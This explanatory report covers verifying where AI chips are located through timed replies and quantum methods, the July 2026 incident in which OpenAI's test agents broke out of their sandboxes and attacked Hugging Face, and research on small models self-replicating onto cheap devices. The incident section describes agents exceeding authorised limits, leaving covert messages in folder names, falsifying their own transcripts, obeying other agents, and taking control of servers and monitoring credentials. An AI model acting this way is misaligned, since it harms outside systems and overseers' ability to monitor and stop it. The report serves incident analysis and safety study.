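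Cristodaro and colleagues prefer narrower measures, such as blocking the addresses that hold stolen money or letting users prove that their funds are clean. These would spare more lawful users, but someone would have to keep the list of bad addresses up to date, and a thief can create a new address in seconds. But the thief still has to find someone to buy the ether for dollars, and an exchange can refuse a customer who won't explain where it came from.

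## Timing signals and AI chips: proving where a computer is

Unlike Tornado Cash, which was on thousands of computers at once, an AI chip is in one place at a time, but people far away may not know where. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips to China, but some that companies sell legally in other countries still end up there. In March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of them. Inspectors can't watch every chip in person, so officials would like to check where chips are from a distance.

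Software on the computer could report its position, but the owner controls the information the software receives. If the software reads coordinates from a satellite receiver, the owner can substitute different numbers or use a nearby radio to send the receiver false signals. *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (Kon, Bigagli and colleagues, 2026) mentions other tricks, such as resetting the computer's clock or routing its traffic through a machine elsewhere. Network addresses were a poor guide to the location of botnets, and they are even less useful when the owner is trying to mislead, which a company that has moved its chips illegally has good reason to do.

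### What a timed reply can show

Suppose a computer in Kuala Lumpur, the *verifier*, sends a random number to a chip that is supposed to be nearby. The chip combines the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. If the chip is at a distance d and the signals travel at speed v, the whole exchange takes T = 2d/v + t, where t is the time the chip needs to work out its answer. No signal can travel faster than light, whose speed is c, so

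d ≤ c(T − t)/2.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds and t is close to zero, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so the limit is about 1,000 km if the signals went by fibre both ways. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, because a cheat might have a faster link, such as radio. Mainland China is more than 1,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so even the larger figure would rule out a chip there.

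The chip's owner can delay the reply for as long as he likes, which makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem nearer, he would have to send a signal faster than light or answer before the question arrived. The verifier prevents early answers by choosing a number that nobody can predict.

A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near, but a slow one is poor evidence of distance, because it could come from a chip in China or from one on a congested network in Malaysia. Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, note that ordinary communications often add delays of milliseconds, which cause errors of hundreds of kilometres.

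The verifier also has to avoid overestimating t. Suppose it allows 4 milliseconds for the calculation, but the owner has found a way to do it in 1. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the verifier will conclude that the chip is within 900 km, when it could be 1,350 km away. Setting t to zero avoids this mistake but gives a looser limit.

Cryptographers call this method distance bounding. Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced it in 1993 to prevent a fraud in which criminals relay messages between a customer's bank card and a genuine cash machine somewhere else. The card times the genuine machine's replies to check that it is nearby. One verifier can only establish that a device is within a certain distance, which defines a circle around the verifier. Several verifiers in different places can narrow the device's position to the area where their circles overlap.

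### How accomplices can fake a position

The chip in Kuala Lumpur had a secret key. Timing is much less reliable when the device being tested (the *prover*) has no secret and its position is its only credential. In *Position Based Cryptography* (2009), Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved that, in that case, cooperating cheats can defeat any proof of position that uses only ordinary, or "classical", messages.

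Suppose two verifiers are 600 km apart and the prover claims to be halfway between them. Each verifier sends half of a question, and both halves reach the midpoint after 1 millisecond. An honest prover answers at once, so both verifiers have the answer after 2 milliseconds.

Now suppose that nobody is at the midpoint, but two accomplices are 150 km from it, one on either side. The left-hand accomplice receives the left half of the question at 0.5 milliseconds, keeps a copy and passes the message on to his partner. The right half reaches him at 1.5 milliseconds. He works out the answer, and the left-hand verifier receives it at 2 milliseconds, exactly on time. His partner does the same on the other side, so the verifiers cannot tell that the midpoint is empty.

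The theorem assumes that the cheats can be anywhere except the claimed position, as CWI's *What is position-based cryptography?* explains, and that they can copy and relay messages without delay. *Position-Based Cryptography*, the journal version of the paper, states that the result holds even if the cheats have limited computing power.

*Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with two verifiers, the accomplices must still be inside an ellipsoid around the verifiers, because answers from anywhere outside it would arrive too late. The ellipsoid includes both verifiers and everything on the line between them. This could be enough to show that someone who can answer the questions is in the right part of the world, but not in a particular building.

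Chandran and colleagues also found that proof is possible if the cheats can store only a limited amount of data. One verifier sends a huge stream of random data, and another sends a short key that determines how to calculate the answer from it. The data and key reach the claimed position together, so an honest prover there can do the calculation as the data go past. An accomplice closer to the first verifier receives the data before the key, and can't store enough of the data to do the calculation when the key arrives. Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues (2017), in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity*, note that the security proofs need another strong restriction on the cheats. Storage is cheap and getting cheaper, so assuming a storage limit is risky when trying to catch a well-funded smuggler.

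A secret key is a more practical solution. Suppose the chip is really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, and an accomplice near the verifier tries to answer for it. Without the key, he has to forward the question to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, which takes more than 16 milliseconds. So the response time still limits how far away the device holding the key can be.

According to *Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons* (2025), a classical proof of position is secure only if the parties have already established a shared private key, which requires physical contact. This is a serious difficulty for strangers, but a chipmaker can put a key in each chip at the factory. However, Kavuri and colleagues warn that anyone who extracts the key or clones the hardware can fake the chip's position. The chip's owner can spend months in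 a laboratory trying to do either.

### Using photons that nobody can copy

The accomplices' trick works because they can copy a message. Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, such as the polarisation of a single photon. So in quantum position verification, a verifier can send the prover a photon along with the classical question. The two halves of the question together determine how the prover should measure the photon, and the prover sends back the result as the answer.

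In the earlier example, the left-hand accomplice would receive the photon at 0.5 milliseconds but not learn how to measure it until 1.5 milliseconds. If he measures it straight away, he has to guess how and will often get the wrong answer. If he waits, he can still answer the left-hand verifier on time, but his answer will reach the right-hand verifier a millisecond late.

The accomplices can get around this if they share enough pairs of entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated even when they are far apart. In *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography*, Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues proved that no quantum protocol is secure against cheats with unlimited entanglement. Researchers therefore try to design tests that an honest prover can pass with one photon at a time, while a cheat would need far more quantum equipment.

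Kavuri and colleagues tested such a system with two verifiers 195 metres apart and a prover between them. Their method requires trust in the clocks and other classical devices, but not in the quantum equipment. In 2024 they ran a basic version 232 times, for two minutes each, and the prover passed 224 times. Accomplices who shared no entanglement would have had at most a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of passing, but they could have broken this version by sharing two entangled pairs like those in the experiment. Kavuri and colleagues show that longer questions would make cheating harder.

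Fan-Yuan and colleagues placed two verifiers 2 km apart and located a prover to within 75 metres. They used a hollow fibre, in which light travels nearly as fast as in a vacuum, because small delays matter at this scale. The prover needed 117 billionths of a second just to look up how to measure the photon, long enough for light to travel 35 metres.

Kon and colleagues at the bank JPMorganChase and the company Qunnect published the latest experiment on 22 September 2026. They used equipment that anyone can buy. Their prover created pairs of entangled photons, kept one of each pair and sent the other through ordinary fibre to a verifier about 60 metres away. Fibre loses many photons, and in other designs a cheat can pretend that a photon got lost whenever he doesn't know the answer. In this design, the photon that may be lost is the one sent to the verifier. Its loss can't depend on which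 measurement the question calls for, so the verifier can safely ignore the rounds where it is lost.

Kon and colleagues collected 260,000 usable rounds in just under 22 minutes and established that the prover was within 58 metres of one verifier and 65 metres of the other. The prover passed narrowly, with an error rate of 1.23% against a maximum of 1.31%, and it detected its photon in 19.96% of the rounds against a minimum of 19.86%. The security claim for this run covers only cheaters who use the same attack independently in every round and can evaluate the rule for choosing measurements only a limited number of times. Even those cheaters could have up to a 1% chance of passing. The researchers expect better hardware to reduce the collection time to under a second.

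It isn't clear that these experiments would help to find smuggled AI chips. They show that a quantum measurement took place in a small region, and an AI chip can't make such a measurement. A data centre could install a quantum device next to its chips, but if the owner then moved the chips and left the device behind, the device would still pass the location test. Officials who only want to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China also don't need to locate it within 60 metres.

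### Tracking exported chips

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose updating the firmware (built-in software) of AI chips so that governments can locate them. They call this a "tame" technical problem, in contrast to the messier work of enforcing export controls. Timing a chip's reply is fairly simple, but keeping a key secret from the chip's owner may not be.

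Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, the bill would have given companies six months after it became law to equip export-controlled chips with a "location verification mechanism". It would also have required exporters to tell the Commerce Department if someone diverted or tampered with their chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026.

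In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites unnamed sources who said his was the last approval supporters needed to include it. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Eastland reports that the Act would now require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". If companies can choose between the two, some might comply by keeping careful records of their chips, without timing any replies.

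Nvidia, whose chips these rules mainly concern, already has tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers that sends Nvidia information about the chips. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the kind of chip most AI companies use.) Installing it was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software covered more than 100,000 chips by then.

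Nobody seems to have published an independent field test of the software. PC Guide describes it as about as accurate as estimates based on network addresses, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA software service tracks GPU location* says it indicates the country a chip is in. That may be precise enough for export controls, but accuracy with honest customers doesn't show that the software resists cheating. A smuggler can easily use a false network address but would find it much harder to fake a quick reply from a chip with a secret key.

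It therefore matters whether the chip or the server answers the timing messages. If the server's software can answer by itself, a smuggler could leave the server in Malaysia and send the chips to China. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can sign a report on their own configuration with a built-in certificate, which shows that they are genuine and haven't been tampered with. The older Hopper chips can't do this in Fleet Intelligence. A signature also takes time to compute. If it took 5 milliseconds and the verifier couldn't safely subtract that time, the limit on the chip's distance would grow by 750 km.

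In August 2025, Nvidia argued that a switch for disabling chips remotely would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a good argument against a kill switch but a weaker one against a timed reply, which doesn't require giving anyone the power to turn the chip off. An industry group that includes Nvidia had also said that tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible. That position is harder for Nvidia to maintain now that it requires customers to use tracking software.

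Privacy depends on what else the software sends. A timed reply reveals little apart from distance, but Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how busy the chips are, how much power they use and what errors they make. An AI company might not want Nvidia to know when it is training a new model. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

The software is free, but The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the Chip Security Act could create new costs for Nvidia. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at a company that sells Nvidia's products in Malaysia, told Martin that he supported safeguards but that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He was willing to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

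### What the chip's position leaves open

A chip that passes a timing test was within a certain distance when it replied. Its owner could move it the next day, so the verifier has to keep testing. A smuggled chip will probably stop answering. Officials can then tell that something has changed, but the chip may be in China, broken, or still in Malaysia with the software removed. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites, which would help distinguish these cases. But the company hasn't announced any penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

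Officials who know where a chip is can work out which country's police can enter the building and which company to ask about its customers, but not what program the chip is running. A signed report that the chip's firmware is genuine doesn't show this either, because the same chip with the same firmware can train a new model or answer questions about recipes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, treat finding chips and checking what they do as separate tasks. They think reliable checks on how chips are used would probably require inspectors to have continuing physical access.

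The chip's position also doesn't show who is using it. Companies serve one model from many sites, and its users can be anywhere. Some Chinese companies rent computing power in foreign data centres, so they don't need to smuggle chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, partly to stop such rentals. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate them directly.

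To enforce those rules, officials would have to look at contracts, payments and login records. A chip in Kuala Lumpur will respond to a verifier across the street in under a millisecond even if an engineer in Shenzhen is renting it and using it all day.

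## OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026: how observers found them

An AI company can know where its chips are without knowing what the programs on them are doing. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's research computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't notice, and although Hugging Face did, it couldn't tell whose agents they were. The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident only a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

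The agents were language models with tools such as a command line and a browser. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well they could attack software, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from the internet and the other agents. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to customers.

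Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two staff members of the research institute METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove anything that wasn't already public, and its own report drew on their findings, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

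### Who noticed what, and when

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents in an internal software store |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees some of the messages and some forbidden use of the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool gives an alert. OpenAI's responders trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the agents' activity makes the store crash, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the store offline |
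| 7–8 July | Tests resume. Agents reach the internet again and start new message boards |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its users |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets an alert about its internal systems and begins stopping the tests |
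| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Press accounts give other dates, partly because they describe different things. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents attacked for six days. By 13 July they had been exchanging messages for about that long, but they had been inside Hugging Face's production systems for only the last three days.

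The companies' own records don't match perfectly either. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* follows the revisions to both companies' accounts. According to Dubach, Hugging Face dates the first recovered administrator-level command on an outside sandbox to 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first time its agents ran code in what seems to be the same sandbox to 08:30 that day. Each time is only that of the earliest event somebody recovered.

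### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face learned a lot about the attacker, but not where it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had identified an autonomous system of AI agents and reconstructed more than 17,000 events, but didn't know which model was behind them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without being able to name a suspect. Even reading the logs was difficult because, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, AI providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead used an openly available Chinese model on its own hardware.

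OpenAI found the connection to the attack on Hugging Face while investigating a 19 July alert about its agents' activity on its own systems, which had played no part in the attack. In the files it preserved during that investigation, OpenAI found passwords and access keys belonging to Hugging Face. When it passed them on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also seen the network name of OpenAI's software store, and an account on an outside service that OpenAI's agents had used. Any one of these could conceivably have been a coincidence, since other people can find leaked passwords too, but together they left little doubt about the connection.

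OpenAI's failure to act on the earlier warnings is harder to excuse. On 27 June its responders knew that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, yet they let the test continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. They repaired the store and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't understand at the time that the agents' messages mattered.

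OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but an alarm is easier to build once the details of the attack are known. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June.

### What the count of 1,200 includes

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never found the board. An "agent" here is one run of either of two models on one task, with its own sandbox and its own transcript of its actions and reasoning. This is close to what philosophers call a virtual instance.

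The agents began their messages with "zz", which put them at the top of a list that the store's usual tool sorted in reverse alphabetical order. To find the relevant transcripts, OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the name of the part of the store that held the messages, followed by "zz". It found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The search would probably also catch an agent that had read the messages without writing any.

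The figure of 700 depends more on judgment. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and mark any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly helped the attack, such as searching the web for leaked passwords. So 700 agents took part, but many fewer may have entered one of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's report doesn't give a number, though the company told the Washington Examiner that METR's figure was accurate.

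Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

Hugging Face could hardly have worked out these numbers itself. Its logs recorded 17,613 actions (the sum of its daily totals), but not how many agents took them. The agents also shared passwords, so a hundred of them could look like one busy user. Early accounts assumed there had been only one or two.

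Even the agents had trouble telling one another apart. They gave themselves names, often based on their tasks, but anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent said on the board that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began publishing cryptographic keys and signing their messages, so that others could check that each message came from the holder of the matching private key. By the end of that day at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board contained 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

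### Notes that outlasted the agents

OpenAI ran the software store, a program called Artifactory, so that agents could install software without using the internet. All the agents shared this store and could create folders in it, and they used the folder names as messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, splitting each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces short enough to fit in a folder name.

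The main board began when an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget found the board. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the second agent went on to give hundreds of assignments to others. The two shared no memory except what was on the board.

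Sandboxes sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent history, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent remarked in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending.

Part of the group's memory was therefore outside the machines that ran the agents. An investigator who searched every sandbox would have missed it, and when an agent was stopped, its notes remained for the next one to use. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found a stored key and some code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the store without working out the method again.

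Erasing the messages didn't solve the problem either. OpenAI wiped them all when it rebuilt the store on 6 July, but agents were leaving new ones two days later. These agents couldn't have read the old board, but OpenAI had trained the research model while that board was in use, and later found that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. The habit of leaving messages seems to have survived in the model's weights.

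Some of the notes were on other companies' websites. The agents stored passwords, files and results in an account on a software-hosting service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They had found the account's password in a public archive. They also used public datasets on Hugging Face's own site, without the company's knowledge, to send commands to the servers they had broken into and to collect the results.

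OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95% of the unauthorised messages in its store during the attack. The estimate excludes messages on outside websites, which Wijk and colleagues think were a small minority, judging from the transcripts. Those transcripts record agents sending each other files elsewhere.

### How the known extent grew

OpenAI first gave the METR investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and they could identify the author of only three.

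Fifteen is a small sample, so OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced about a quarter of them to an agent in the set. Allowing for some it had overlooked, the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI gave the investigators the 1,196 transcripts from the broader search on their third visit. They then traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the combined collection.

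This is a good method because it compares two separate records. The first 285 transcripts alone would not have revealed that there were about a thousand more. But the method can only find missing agents that wrote on the board, not ones that worked alone or left their notes on another website.

Many transcripts were also missing some activity because of sandbox resets, and agents had deliberately falsified parts of at least 96, so that the transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they point out that more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect. There was far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, even though some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. They didn't catch it lying, but they found that it tended to adopt the point of view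 of the agents it was reading about.

The known extent of the agents' activity outside OpenAI's own network grew more slowly. OpenAI later mentioned limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to Dubach. Its technical report described an agent using somebody else's Hugging Face access key as early as 13 May, during a training run. Outside researchers then found about a dozen more affected websites. By late September more than 100 organisations had received notices, though a notice doesn't necessarily mean that agents broke in.

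After each discovery, the investigators knew of at least one more place to look, but not how many remained. They could compare messages on the message board with transcripts, but there is no such list to sample from for the rest of the internet. OpenAI can search its logs for the addresses its agents contacted, but if an agent went through somebody else's server, the only complete record may be on that server, and the owner may have deleted it or never looked.

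The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. That count includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

### Stopping the agents and repairing the damage

The models ran on OpenAI's own hardware, so the company could stop them once it knew what to stop. Responders began ending the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert, and by the next day they had blocked new ones. They also disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

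OpenAI initially missed a running model even on its own machines. By 23 July its staff had reported that every process using that family of research models was shut down. Six days later they found another version still running, with little traffic. OpenAI moved the weights into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. It has since said it is building tools to stop all tests of a given kind at once.

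Hugging Face did not know where the agents were running, but it contained them six days before OpenAI began stopping the tests. It cancelled the passwords and keys they were using and asked Modal, a cloud company, to shut them out of a customer's sandbox they had taken over. The agents kept running on OpenAI's computers but could no longer get into Hugging Face. Some noted in their reasoning that their access had stopped working, and one decided to wait in case the problem was temporary.

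Luck may also have helped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs, since the agents hadn't been discussing a shared deadline. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

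Stopping the agents didn't undo what they had done to other people's systems. The repairs had to happen one system at a time, usually by whoever owned it:

- Hugging Face rebuilt the servers that the agents had entered, fixed the weaknesses they had used and replaced its passwords and keys. It found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.
- OpenAI arranged the removal of the files that agents had left publicly accessible in the Organization 1 account.
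- JFrog, which makes Artifactory, had to correct flaws in the program itself, because other companies use it too.

Some of what the agents did can't be undone. They downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's source code and put copies of some private data on public pages. OpenAI can delete the copies it finds, but it can't be certain that nobody else downloaded them first.

### Rogue agents or badly set limits?

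Oliver Sourbut, who works on AI safety, distinguishes four types of rogue AI incident: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In the ordinary sense of these terms, the agents clearly did two of the four. They broke out of an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face.

A full escape would mean a model running somewhere its developer couldn't switch it off. OpenAI's report describes no case of agents copying a model's weights to an outside machine. The agents routed commands through other people's servers, so the commands came from outside OpenAI, but the models that chose them stayed on OpenAI's hardware.

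Insider infiltration is harder to judge, because OpenAI itself had put the agents inside its network. But on 19 July some of them gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's servers and read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the company's security monitoring tool. If infiltration means secretly acquiring authority within the organisation that runs the AI, they had at least begun to do that.

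Not everyone accepts the word "rogue" for these events. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a statement in which Modal's technology chief refers to "the rogue agent", but he himself files the incident under "accidental cyberattacks". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this view, the software kept working on a task until it succeeded, as its developers had set it up to do, and the developers had failed to set proper limits.

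OpenAI gave the agents tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent, and had sometimes rewarded it during training for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software it uses in a commercial product, and the rate at which they compromised systems outside their task fell by more than 99%.

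But the agents' instructions limited them to using one particular weakness in one particular program, and many of them could state their limits. The transcripts don't fit Fortune's claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Wijk and colleagues looked for this kind of awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts, but they found it often, and they never found an agent concluding that the attack was part of its task.

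The agents may also have been following instructions from other agents. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, and the message board was full of assignments. About a quarter of the agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason. An agent that joins an attack because another agent asked it to has still broken the rules, but it is a different kind of problem from an agent that had the idea itself.

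Calling the agents "rogue" therefore seems fair if the word means that they crossed limits they understood, but it is misleading if it suggests that they wished Hugging Face harm or that OpenAI could no longer switch them off. OpenAI prefers to call their actions "misaligned" with the goals of their tasks. That term is more precise, but it draws attention away from the people who read the warning on 27 June and let the test continue.

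The disagreement matters most for deciding what to fix. If the limits were badly set, clearer instructions should prevent most of these incidents, and OpenAI's experiments suggest that they would. But preventing most of them may not be enough when agents share what they find. If clearer instructions failed with only 1% of 700 agents, for example, that would still leave seven. In this case, a single agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face login details and posted them where all the others could use them.

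## A model spread over cheap devices, and proposals for stopping one worldwide

OpenAI could switch off the agents that had broken into Hugging Face because they were running on its own computers. It could not have done so if the model behind them had been running on strangers' television boxes. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, argue that small models may be only months away from being able to spread this way without human help. They published their results on 12 October with Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what AI systems can do.

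They have in mind a program that carries a language model's weights from machine to machine, or downloads them again from a public website, and runs the model on the machines it has taken over. Mirai and similar botnet programs follow fixed instructions, but a program containing a language model might work out how to use an unfamiliar device. Zhou and Freeman tested several of the abilities this would require, but only separately, and no small model completed the whole sequence.

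### Fifteen television boxes

To test whether very cheap hardware could run a capable model, the researchers divided Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B among 15 off-brand Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box held two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The model's 26 billion weights would take up 13 gigabytes even if shrunk to half a byte each, as is common for small devices, and each box had only 4 gigabytes of memory.

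For each token, each box in turn computes its two layers and sends the results to the next box. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 300-token reply would take about 13 minutes.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* notes that the boxes benefited from sharing a fast local network. Boxes in different homes would be slower, but perhaps not by much. If each of the 15 steps took an extra 50 milliseconds, that would add 0.75 seconds, and a token would take about 3.3 seconds in total. Most of the delay comes from the boxes' weak processors.

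While it runs like this, the model's physical realisation is a scattered object with parts in 15 places. Someone who seized one device would find two of the model's thirty layers, which can't write a word on their own.

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a small model could set up the software needed to run a model on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has about 9 billion weights, succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, ranging from Apple computers to specialised data-centre chips. But the model ran at a normal speed in these tests. Anthropic estimates that at the speed of the television boxes, the same job would take Qwen 28 to 51 hours and Gemma 71 to 150 hours. By comparison, an ordinary malicious program can start running within seconds on a device its author planned for.

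### The copying test

In a separate test, the researchers placed a model on a network of eight emulated Android devices, which were programs running on Google's cloud computers, and checked whether it could spread to all of them. GLM-5.2, a large model that anyone can download, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other openly available model in the test completed the sequence on its own.

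The devices required no password or other authentication, so getting in was trivial. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that this makes their result an upper bound on how well a model would do in the real world. GLM-5.2 also installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself, because its 744 billion weights take up more than a terabyte. It ran on a separate server throughout, so switching off that server would have ended the spread.

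The test shows that a large model hosted safely elsewhere can install small models on unprotected machines. For now, those small models don't seem able to do the same to other machines.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had already reported that some models found weaknesses in a controlled network and used them to copy weights and the accompanying software to another machine, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. The researchers had deliberately put the weaknesses there and told the models to make the copies. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who took no part in the study, thought the results would look much less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring.

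### A forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman's forecast depends on closing the size gap between the smallest model that can complete the copying test and the largest model that cheap devices can run. GLM-5.2 is about 25 times as large as the models the researchers consider small enough, which have 30 billion weights or fewer. Those smaller models can already do many of the steps, but they make mistakes when they have to do them all in order.

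The researchers looked at how quickly small models have improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of general ability. If the trend continues, small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small models that spread by themselves may be possible soon afterwards.

This forecast is about general ability, so a model could reach GLM-5.2's level on the index and still fail at a long sequence of technical steps. The copying test also had no security defenses to overcome, so passing it would not show that a model could copy itself onto secured machines. A more capable model of the same size would still produce about one token every 2.6 seconds on the same boxes. It might need fewer tokens to finish the job, but not necessarily very few.

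Nobody seems to have published a test of the forecast since October, and the study has mostly led to argument. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it had more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a program that can improvise and doesn't depend on a central service may have no single place to stop it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the chance of this happening was neither zero nor certain and that nobody yet knew what it was, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

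Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) that he would have started to worry around summer 2027. That is only about half a year later than Anthropic's date, so he largely agrees about the direction. He also doubts that developers can prevent this use of openly available models, because people can easily remove built-in safeguards.

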